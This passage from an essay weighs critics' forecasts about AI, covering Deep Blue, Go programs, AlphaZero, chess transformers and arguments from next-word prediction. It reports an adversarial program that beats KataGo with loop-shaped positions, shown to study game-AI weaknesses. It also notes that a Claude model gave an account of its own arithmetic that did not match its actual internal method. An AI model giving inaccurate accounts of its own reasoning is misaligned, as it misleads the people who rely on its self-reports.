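McDermott also asked how anyone knew what grandmasters do. People usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of searching millions of positions, but we are unaware of most of what goes on in our minds. In his example, a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. The right one "just occurs" to him, so we call him insightful. If a computer made the same comparisons, we would see it checking all 10,000 and call it laborious. McDermott thought that grandmasters probably don't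 search as Deep Blue does, but he expected that whatever they do would look equally blind once programmed.

McDermott compared people who deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess to someone who denies that airplanes fly, on the grounds that their wings don't flap.

Hofstadter had used the same image a year earlier to make a different point. After Deep Blue won a single game in the 1996 match, The Spokesman-Review quoted him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that a player can bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". For Hofstadter, flapping stands for thinking itself, so the machine plays chess without thinking, while for McDermott it stands only for the human way of thinking about chess, so the machine thinks in another way.

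Probably no experiment could decide between them, since the answer depends on how broadly we use the word "think". Their disagreement doesn't matter for forecasting, because both men accepted that the machine played extremely well.

### A narrow skill

The best reason not to be very impressed by Deep Blue was that it could only play chess. McDermott himself called it unintelligent for this reason, or at most "a little bit" intelligent. It could win a game, but it couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. These were limits on what it could do, and anyone could have checked them without settling whether it understood chess.

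Deep Blue's skill depended on an exact list of legal moves, a definite end to the game and an evaluation function that people had designed for chess. Few everyday problems come in that form, so the victory gave little reason to expect rapid progress in areas such as translation or household robots. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* similarly distinguished solving a particular, sharply defined problem from simulating thought in general.

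This counts against the optimists as much as the sceptics. Simon and Newell had predicted a computer champion within ten years, as one of several achievements on the way to machines with the full range of human abilities. Hofstadter had thought that a champion would need general intelligence. The computer that became champion had no abilities outside chess.

Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, finding where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Davis held that a reasoner who can do this is far more adaptable than one who can't, and that this would remain true even if a later machine won. This claim about adaptability is plausible, and Deep Blue's win in the rematch didn't refute it, though it did show that a machine without this ability could beat a champion who had it.

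Searle's doubt about whether Deep Blue had literally played chess has no bearing on the quality of its moves, which are on record for other players to study. Hofstadter kept the two matters apart when he later remarked, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" (quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*). He objected that the machine taught us nothing about how people play. That is a serious criticism if the purpose of AI is to explain the human mind, but it doesn't concern how well Deep Blue plays.

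### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is known as the **AI effect**. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with the saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

Korf described a version of it within computer science. Speech recognition, computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) began as parts of AI. As these areas grew, their researchers set up separate conferences and journals, and many stopped calling their work AI. This left AI with its failures and unproven new projects, so it looked less successful than it was.

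It can be reasonable to change one's mind about what a task shows. Before there were chess computers, everyone who played excellent chess could also hold a conversation and learn a new game, so skill at chess was a fair sign of wider abilities. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play excellent chess without those abilities, so it makes sense to conclude that a computer's skill at chess is weak evidence of any other ability.

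Hofstadter revised his view in this way in 1996. He had believed that chess required thought, but after seeing a machine play well without what he called thought, he said he had been wrong. Someone who learns this about chess should also become less confident that other tasks require thought, because that belief rests on the same intuition.

A critic who drops the failed example but stays just as confident in the general rule is being evasive. Papert had described how this could go on forever. However well a machine plays, the critic can say it isn't intelligent because somebody programmed it. If it learns, the critic can say it learned under special conditions, and so on, "always demanding one more line of proof".

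Dreyfus treated the poor chess programs of 1965 as evidence that AI was close to its limits. Anyone who would count failure at chess as evidence in this way must also count a strong chess program as at least some evidence that the limits are further away. That evidence may be weak, because the program is so narrow.

It also helps if the critic names the next task in advance and explains why it should be harder. Some critics did this after 1997, when they said that search would still fail at Go because a player has many more moves to choose from. Their claim met this standard because a program could prove it wrong.

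## Go and the prediction that search would fail

The critics who turned from chess to Go had picked a much harder game for a computer. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to enclose more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. Computers now beat the best human players, but not by exhaustive search, so the critics were partly right.

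### The case against computer Go

The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) appeared less than three months after Deep Blue's victory and gave two reasons why the same approach would fail at Go.

The number of possible moves was one of them. A chess player has about 35 legal moves, compared with about 200 for a Go player. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. The newspaper calculated that a Go program running at Deep Blue's speed would need a year and a half to look fourteen moves ahead, even with pruning.

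The other reason was that nobody had a simple evaluation function for Go. A chess program can begin by counting the pieces, but all the stones in Go are alike. The value of a position depends on which groups of stones are "alive", meaning the opponent can never capture them, and which are "dead", meaning nothing can save them. A single stone can decide whether a group lives or dies. So even a program that could search very deeply would have trouble telling which of the positions it reached were good.

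David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said that a program had to "play smart like a person". His own program recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and used them to narrow the 200 possible moves to five or ten. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps longer. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning the game.

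The article also said that a computer would need the kind of intuitive knowledge that is "the hallmark of human intelligence" to play even a decent game of Go. It said that if a computer ever beat a human champion, that would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence.

### Hsu's forecast

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, took the opposite view in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). The best programs still couldn't beat good human players, but he believed somebody could build a world-champion-level machine within ten years, using essentially the same brute force as Deep Blue.

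Hsu thought better pruning would deal with the number of moves. Alpha-beta pruning cuts the effective number of choices at each turn to about its square root. He wanted to add **null-move pruning**, in which the program runs a shallow search as if it had skipped a turn. If its position still looks good, the opponent has no serious threat, and the program can stop examining that line. He estimated that the two methods together would cut the number of choices to about its fourth root. For Go that is about 3.8, while alpha-beta pruning alone leaves about 5.9 in chess. The search tree in Go would then grow no faster than the one Deep Blue had faced.

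Hsu proposed evaluating the final positions by using small local searches to determine which groups were alive, and storing the answers for reuse. Each evaluation might still take between a thousand and a million steps. He therefore wanted a machine about a million times as fast as Deep Blue, and he expected progress in chips to make one possible by 2017.

### Playing out the game at random

Progress came from a different kind of search, **Monte Carlo tree search**, which researchers began to apply to Go around 2005. In its simplest form, it evaluates a position by playing many random games from there to the end and counting the wins. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives the example of a program that wins 73% of its random games after move A and 54% after move B, and so chooses A.

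The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It follows the branches of its game tree from the current position to a position at the edge of the tree.
2. It plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It records the win or loss for every position it passed through in the tree.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

The program spends more of its simulations on moves that have done well so far, but also tries moves it has simulated only a few times. Its final choice doesn't depend on win rate alone, because a rate based on few games is unreliable. A move that won 65,000 games out of 100,000 is a safer choice than one that won 7 out of 10, even though its win rate is 65% rather than 70%.

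This method avoided the need for an evaluation function, because anyone who knows the rules can tell who has won a finished game. In 2009 Fuego, a program developed by Schaeffer, Müller and others, beat the leading professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. It considered millions of moves per turn, but its makers called it a "know-nothing machine". By 2014 the best programs, with little that people would call intuition, played like very strong amateurs on the full board, which is well beyond a decent game of Go.

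### AlphaGo's two networks

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its training.

DeepMind's researchers first trained a **policy network** to predict expert players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move 57% of the time in positions it hadn't seen. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to win more often. Without any search, the improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

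They also trained a **value network** to estimate who would win from a given position. When they first trained it on complete human games, the network memorised how those games had ended and did much worse on new ones. They fixed this by generating 30 million positions, each from a separate game that AlphaGo had played against itself, and training the network on those. Its error on new positions was then almost the same as on its training positions. In the sense used earlier, it had acquired some functional understanding that the first version lacked.

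During a game, the policy network suggests moves worth examining. To evaluate the positions it reaches, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. To decide which move to explore next, it picks the one with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far. P is the probability the policy network gave to the move, n is the number of times the program has explored the move, and N is the sum of n over all the moves available in that position. The constant c controls how strongly the search favors moves it has explored less.

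Suppose that c is 1 and the program has run 64 simulations. Move A has a probability of 0.6, and 59 simulations have gone through it with an average result of 0.6, where 1 is a certain win. Move B has a probability of 0.3, and only 5 simulations have gone through it, with an average of 0.5. Their scores are

A: 0.6 + 0.6 × 8 / 60 = 0.68

B: 0.5 + 0.3 × 8 / 6 = 0.90.

Although A has done better so far, the program explores B next because it has hardly explored B. If B's average stays at 0.5, its score falls with each visit, and after eight more simulations A has the higher score again. If B turns out to be better than it looked, its average rises and the program keeps exploring it. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most.

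### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and move 37

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Silver and Hassabis (2016) recalled in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected this to take at least another ten years.

Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of the previous decade, was a much stronger opponent. Before his match against AlphaGo in March 2016, he said he was confident he would win. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, AlphaGo won four of the five games, losing only the fourth. In May 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

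The most famous move of the Lee match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely play at that stage, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand.

The formula above explains how a program that learned from human games could play such a move. A very low P delays a move, but the bonus for an unexplored move grows as the program simulates others, so the program eventually tries it. If the results are good, Q then outweighs P. Knowledge of human play could therefore guide AlphaGo's search without limiting it.

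Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was also a surprise. AlphaGo had rated it very unlikely, and afterwards it misjudged the position and played badly. One game is weak evidence, but it suggested that the program's judgement could fail in positions it hadn't predicted.

### Dates and methods

Hut's estimate of a hundred years or more was wrong, since AlphaGo beat Lee in less than nineteen. He said nothing about what method would work. Like Dreyfus in 1965, he relied on how badly the programs of his day played. They did play badly, but that was little evidence of how fast they would improve.

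Fotland gave no date, and his remark about brute force has held up well. Alpha-beta search, which had worked so well in chess, never became effective in Go. He was only half right that a program would have to play like a person. AlphaGo does resemble a person in considering a few promising moves and judging positions at a glance. But Fotland had overlooked methods that were neither exhaustive nor human, such as playing out huge numbers of semi-random games, which programs before AlphaGo relied on to reach strong amateur level.

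Hsu predicted the date correctly but was wrong about the method. He had wanted to examine vastly more positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer against Fan Hui. His correct date wasn't entirely luck, since he expected a large increase in computing power and AlphaGo needed one. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. But AlphaGo depended equally on advances in neural networks, which were not part of his argument.

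Anyone who agreed with Fotland in 1997 had good grounds for saying that Deep Blue's method would fail at Go. To reach Hut's estimate of a hundred years, they also had to assume that nobody would find another method in that time, and they had much less evidence for that.

AlphaGo, like Deep Blue, could play only one game, although the newspaper had suggested that a computer champion would show AI catching up with human intelligence.

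### Was it still "mere search"?

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, is a good test of the possible objection that AlphaGo only searched more cleverly than Deep Blue, with some help from human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and a separate copy learned each game by playing against itself.

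In chess, DeepMind matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, a leading program that used alpha-beta search and an evaluation function designed by people. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000, yet AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72. AlphaZero made up for searching less with what its network had learned about which moves to examine and how to judge the resulting positions.

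Still, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and had a minute for each move, so it could search about 4.8 million positions before moving. Researchers have to test the network without search to find out how much it can do alone.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million chess games from Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This gave them about 15 billion examples, on which they trained a network to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and chooses the highest, without working through the opponent's replies.

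The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in blitz, a very fast form of chess. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 230-point lead should win about 79% of games. The network also solved about 95% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It couldn't have memorised most of them, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data.

But it was rated only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several explanations. Human and computer ratings on Lichess may not be comparable, people resign lost games while programs play on, and programs may be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves looked certain to win, it could switch between plans without carrying any of them out. The researchers used Stockfish to help it choose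 in these positions, so it did rely on some search.

Later networks are stronger. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained one on games played by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. It scored 2374, compared with 2299 for the earlier network on the same scale, using less than a fiftieth of the computation. When it evaluated the position after every legal move, it reached 2466. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call the strength of such networks "master" instead of "grandmaster", because the ratings depend heavily on the opponents and nobody has tested the networks in slow tournament games. Even at master strength, they play far better than most people who take up chess.

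The networks may do something like searching internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found signs that one of Leela's networks represents future moves while choosing its next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions. Even if this counts as search, nobody programmed it, and it happens within a single pass through the network, so it has little in common with the blind enumeration that people objected to in Deep Blue.

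*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White could give checkmate in one move. A Leela network gave that move a probability of 29% and another move 36%. The researchers traced this to the network giving too much weight to defensive considerations involving the pawn on g2, which biased it towards a more cautious move. A very shallow search would have found the checkmate.

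Search still adds a great deal of playing strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network's rating rose from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. The strongest programs combine search with learned evaluation. Stockfish now uses a small neural network to judge positions. It led Leela by 3652 to 3444 in one set of computer ratings in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

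But search can't always make up for poor judgement, as a game between the two programs showed. Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report that Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as easily winning. It went on overrating its chances for more than a hundred moves, and the game ended in a draw. Their network, without searching, gave a probability of 93% to the only move that saved the game and rated a draw the most likely result. "It only searches" would have been a useful warning about Stockfish in this position, because its search relied on an evaluation that didn't recognise the fortress.

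### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

The strongest evidence for the critics comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero and is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but was weak enough for human amateurs to beat easily.

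The attacking program won by letting KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a loop, and then surrounding the loop from outside. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save its stones. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, so more search did not reliably prevent it.

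The 1997 article said that a Go player must learn to sense which groups are alive and which are dead. KataGo does this extremely well in ordinary games, where groups seldom form loops, but fails when they do. It seems to have learned a method that works on common positions rather than the general rule. That is a lack of functional understanding, and it led to failure where one would expect it, on unfamiliar versions of the task.

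KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then retrained the attacking program, which won 65% of its games against KataGo's network of December 2023. The developer added examples of the new attack, and the researchers found another that won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. All these attacks used loops, with variations in shape that a human player could easily handle. The extra training had made KataGo harder to beat but hadn't removed the weakness as of the May 2024 network.

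Even so, the forecast that computers would need a century to beat people at Go was wrong. KataGo beats even the best players when they play normally. A critic in 1997 who said that programs would never really understand living and dead groups could have predicted that some positions would fool them, but not which positions, or that the programs would become superhuman anyway. Wang and his colleagues found the weakness by training a program to look for it.

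### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A study of AlphaZero suggests the opposite. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) asked whether the program had learned chess ideas that people didn't already have. They searched its internal activity for patterns connected with its choice of plans. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that were not typical of human games, then found chess positions to illustrate each one.

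Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions. The sample was small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Still, if AlphaZero had merely stored good moves for particular positions, the grandmasters would have had little to carry over to new ones. The result is some evidence that the program had learned general ideas, including a few that were new to experts.

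This is compatible with KataGo's weakness. The studies concern different programs and different games, but a single program could easily have both, because functional understanding can be excellent in some kinds of position and missing in others. An ordinary opponent may never come across such a gap, but someone determined to beat the program can look for one and use it in every game.

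## What follows from training a model to predict the next word

Calling a chatbot "just autocomplete" is like saying that Deep Blue only searched. Both remarks describe how a system works, but people often treat them as settling what it can do. Deep Blue's programmers could explain how it chose its moves because they had written the procedure, whereas a language model's developers write only the training procedure and then have to find out what the model has learned.

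### The argument from autocomplete

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) quotes several versions of the argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes LLMs as "little more than autocomplete on steroids", and the writer Cal Newport says that ChatGPT "doesn't create, it imitates". Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A critic could add the premise that text prediction fully explains what a chatbot does, but they point out that nobody knows how to show this.

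Cappelen and Dever defend the view that chatbots have minds, but the argument from next-word training is more interesting as a forecast of ability. A careful critic might argue that pre-training rewards a model only for giving a high probability to the token that came next, and that the model can earn much of that reward from surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. When it writes, it produces one token at a time and can't erase any. The critic would therefore expect it to do well when its answer resembles familiar text, to fail when it has to plan ahead, and to lose its way in long answers.

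Researchers have tested all of these predictions.

### What the objective rewards

Pre-training reduces the average of the penalties described earlier. For a text of N tokens, that average is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

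The formula contains only these probabilities. It places no restriction on how the network works them out.

Suppose the text contains "4,817 + 2,694 = 7,511". A network that can predict only that a four-digit number comes next has to spread its probability over 9,000 possibilities, so its penalty for the answer is about 9.1. A network that can add gets a penalty close to zero. A network could also memorise the answers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no training text contains more than a tiny fraction of those. On new sums, a network with a general method of adding gets a lower penalty than one with a table of memorised answers.

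Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses the example of a detective novel. On the last page the detective says "the murderer is", and the next word is a name. To predict the name well, a reader must follow the clues. If there are ten suspects, a model that ignores the clues might give the right name a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of 2.3. A model that has solved the case might give it 0.9, for a penalty of 0.1.

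The example shows that next-word prediction can reward reasoning, but the reward is small. The novel might be 100,000 tokens long, so solving the murder would reduce the average penalty per token by only about 0.00002. The model could gain far more by learning the author's style. It might also guess the murderer from genre conventions, by picking the suspect who seemed least likely.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) compares training with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple objective can lead to complicated behaviour, but researchers have to look inside a particular model to find out which methods it has learned.

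### Boards, rhymes and orbits

In the 2022 paper *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. The model learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. A version whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

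Li and his colleagues then trained a second network to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and this network usually succeeded. This alone wouldn't show that the model used the information, so they altered the activity as if a disc had changed colour. The model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. It had learned to keep track of the board because doing so helped it predict the next move.

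Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports evidence of planning in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked it to continue the rhyme. Before it had written any of the second line, its internal activity already represented the words "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had therefore chosen a rhyme in advance and written towards it, although it produced only one token at a time. Planning a line of verse is much simpler than planning a research project, but the result refutes the claim that a next-word predictor can't look beyond the next word.

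The same model also carried out intermediate steps without writing them down. Keller and Eisenmann recount that when it was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. It used neither a lookup table nor the method children learn at school. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

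These explanations cover only part of what happens in a model. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The critics' best evidence comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 paper by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current LLMs, on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains all those orbits with one formula, in which the force between two bodies grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this formula, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces. The law that best fitted its answers looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar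 systems to another.

Similarly, the astronomer Johannes Kepler could describe the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, but he could not have worked out from those ellipses how a cannonball falls.

Vafa's team also tested models trained on Othello. When they trained these models further to report the whole board, the models often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the real one. Such boards require the same prediction, so next-move training does little directly to make a model distinguish them. This qualifies the earlier Othello result but doesn't overturn it, because a model can keep track of a board well enough to predict moves and still lack a representation it can easily use for other purposes.

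Next-word training has produced more than word statistics, contrary to what some critics predicted. But a model can predict well without having found the underlying law, as the orbits example shows.

### When the training text gives away the answer

Next-token training can also fail to teach a network a skill it is able to learn. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan built a simple case in their 2024 paper *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

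In one task, an imaginary town has five roads leading out of it, each passing through a string of villages and never meeting the others. The model receives a scrambled list of pairs of neighbouring places and must write out the route from the town to a given place at the end of one road. The only hard part is choosing the first village, because after that there is only one way to go.

During training, the model predicts each place on the route after seeing the correct places before it. Once it has seen the first village, it can get the rest right by looking up the next neighbour in the list. It quickly learns to do this, and then the rest of the route no longer teaches it anything about finding a path. The first village alone isn't enough to teach it that. When the model has to write a route by itself, it picks a road at random and follows it correctly to the end, so it reaches the right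 destination about one time in five.

The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so unfamiliarity can't explain the failure. The network was also able to learn the task. It succeeded when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it to write the route backwards from the destination, because there is only one way back to the town from any village.

This weakness of next-token training could affect ordinary text. A published proof, for example, may begin with a clever choice whose purpose becomes clear only at the end, and leave out the failed attempts that led to it. A model trained on such proofs learns to predict the later steps with that choice already given. But the remedy suggests only that the model failed because the text put the answer before the work needed to find it. The model may succeed if it does the work first.

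### What a transformer can compute in one pass

There are also mathematical limits on what a transformer can work out before it writes a token. It has a fixed number of layers, and information goes through them once per token. Each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel, so a longer problem means more computation in each layer but no additional layers.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer whose internal numbers have limited precision can do no more than a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰. The depth of these circuits stays the same however long the input is.

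In a shell game, somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and then repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. Suppose a model reads the list of swaps and has to name the right cup straight away. If a widely believed conjecture in circuit complexity is true, no transformer of fixed size can do this correctly for games of every length. It may manage ten swaps, or a hundred, but it would fail on some longer games.

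A person with a pencil would write down where the ball is after each swap, and a model can do the same. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from the result of the last one. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*:

| Number of intermediate steps | What the transformer can compute |
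|---|---|
| None | At most what shallow circuits can |
| Grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Only slightly more |
| Grows in proportion to the input's length | Any task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as the shell game |
| Grows as a power of the input's length | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in this way |

The last row covers most of what computer scientists regard as practical to compute. So even if a transformer provably can't solve a problem in one pass, a chatbot may still be able to solve it by writing out its working. However, the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them, as the example of the five roads illustrates.

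Models can do much longer calculations when they write out the steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. When the models had to answer directly, even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason in writing before it answers, could add more than a hundred. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't fully explain the difference, because a shallow circuit can in principle add a long list of numbers. The models had apparently not learned to do this in one pass.

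### Training that rewards the result

Post-training makes "it only predicts text" an incomplete description of a model. Suppose a model writes sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem, and three reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the tokens in those three more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. The probabilities then reflect what has led to correct answers, and no longer estimate how a person would have continued the text.

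AlphaGo's policy network went through the same change when DeepMind trained it first to predict human moves and then to win games. The adjusted network still gave a probability to each possible move, but describing it as only predicting human moves would have been a poor guide to how well it played.

Lin stresses that post-training changes the predictor itself rather than adding a filter on top of it. Lin also distinguishes the model from the product around it. A program can treat some of the model's output as instructions, such as a database query, and add the result to the model's input. GeneGPT, a system of this kind, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model in GeneGPT still predicted one token at a time.

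Critics can fairly reply that much of what a model knows still comes from pre-training, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. If so, progress should be fast on these tasks and slower elsewhere, which is a different forecast from the original argument's.

### LeCun's error argument

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has given the best-known mathematical argument against language models. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

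P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If *e* is 0.01, this gives

0.99^100 ≈ 37% for 100 tokens, and

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004% for 1,000 tokens.

LeCun concluded that models of this type are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The trade publication PPC Land reported that he presented the formula again in September 2025. In April 2026 he still saw LLMs as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University (2026).

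The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies the assumptions behind it: every token carries the same risk of error, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one.

The risk of error almost certainly varies from token to token. After "the United States of", almost any model will write "America", whereas one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite measurements suggesting that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of error and the rest are safe, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99^90, or about 40%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens carried that risk, as LeCun assumes. The chance still falls exponentially with length if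 the number of risky tokens grows in proportion to length. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number grows more slowly, but they haven't fitted their model to data.

Errors aren't independent either, and accuracy can fall faster than the formula implies. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, adding one number at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model in the main test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted mistakes into the model's earlier answers in the conversation record. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less susceptible. One would expect this from a system trained to continue text, since a text full of errors will probably continue with more errors.

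The online forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* includes a similar argument in LeCun's defence. A chatbot analysing a chess game may write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books seldom contain this mistake, so the model has learned little about how to continue after it, and its text drifts further from its training data. Another participant replied that models can reason in writing, notice a wrong answer and correct it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up.

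That reply identifies the assumption that matters most. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, but that once it is off course, each further token has a 10% chance of bringing it back. In a long answer, the chance of being on course at any given point settles at

0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 91%,

whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or a million. Miranda proposes testing whether a model of this kind fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, especially when a program checks each step.

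Post-training seems to make recovery from mistakes common. When Sinha and colleagues repeated their experiment with models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, past mistakes no longer made new ones more likely. In a separate test, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while the next best model managed 432. If each addition had carried a 1% risk of an error it couldn't recover from, GPT-5's chance of success would have been about one in three billion.

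Even on LeCun's assumptions, the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on length. If *e* is the error rate per step, a model succeeds half the time at a length of about 0.69/*e*, which is 69 steps when *e* is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would look trivial, because the score would rise only from 99% to 99.9%.

LLMs still write one token after another, which was the feature LeCun blamed, even if one counts reinforcement learning and written reasoning as the "major redesign" he said was necessary. In the same slides he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things such models were not good for. In 2025 LLMs reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and current agents use tools routinely.

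### What happens in long tasks

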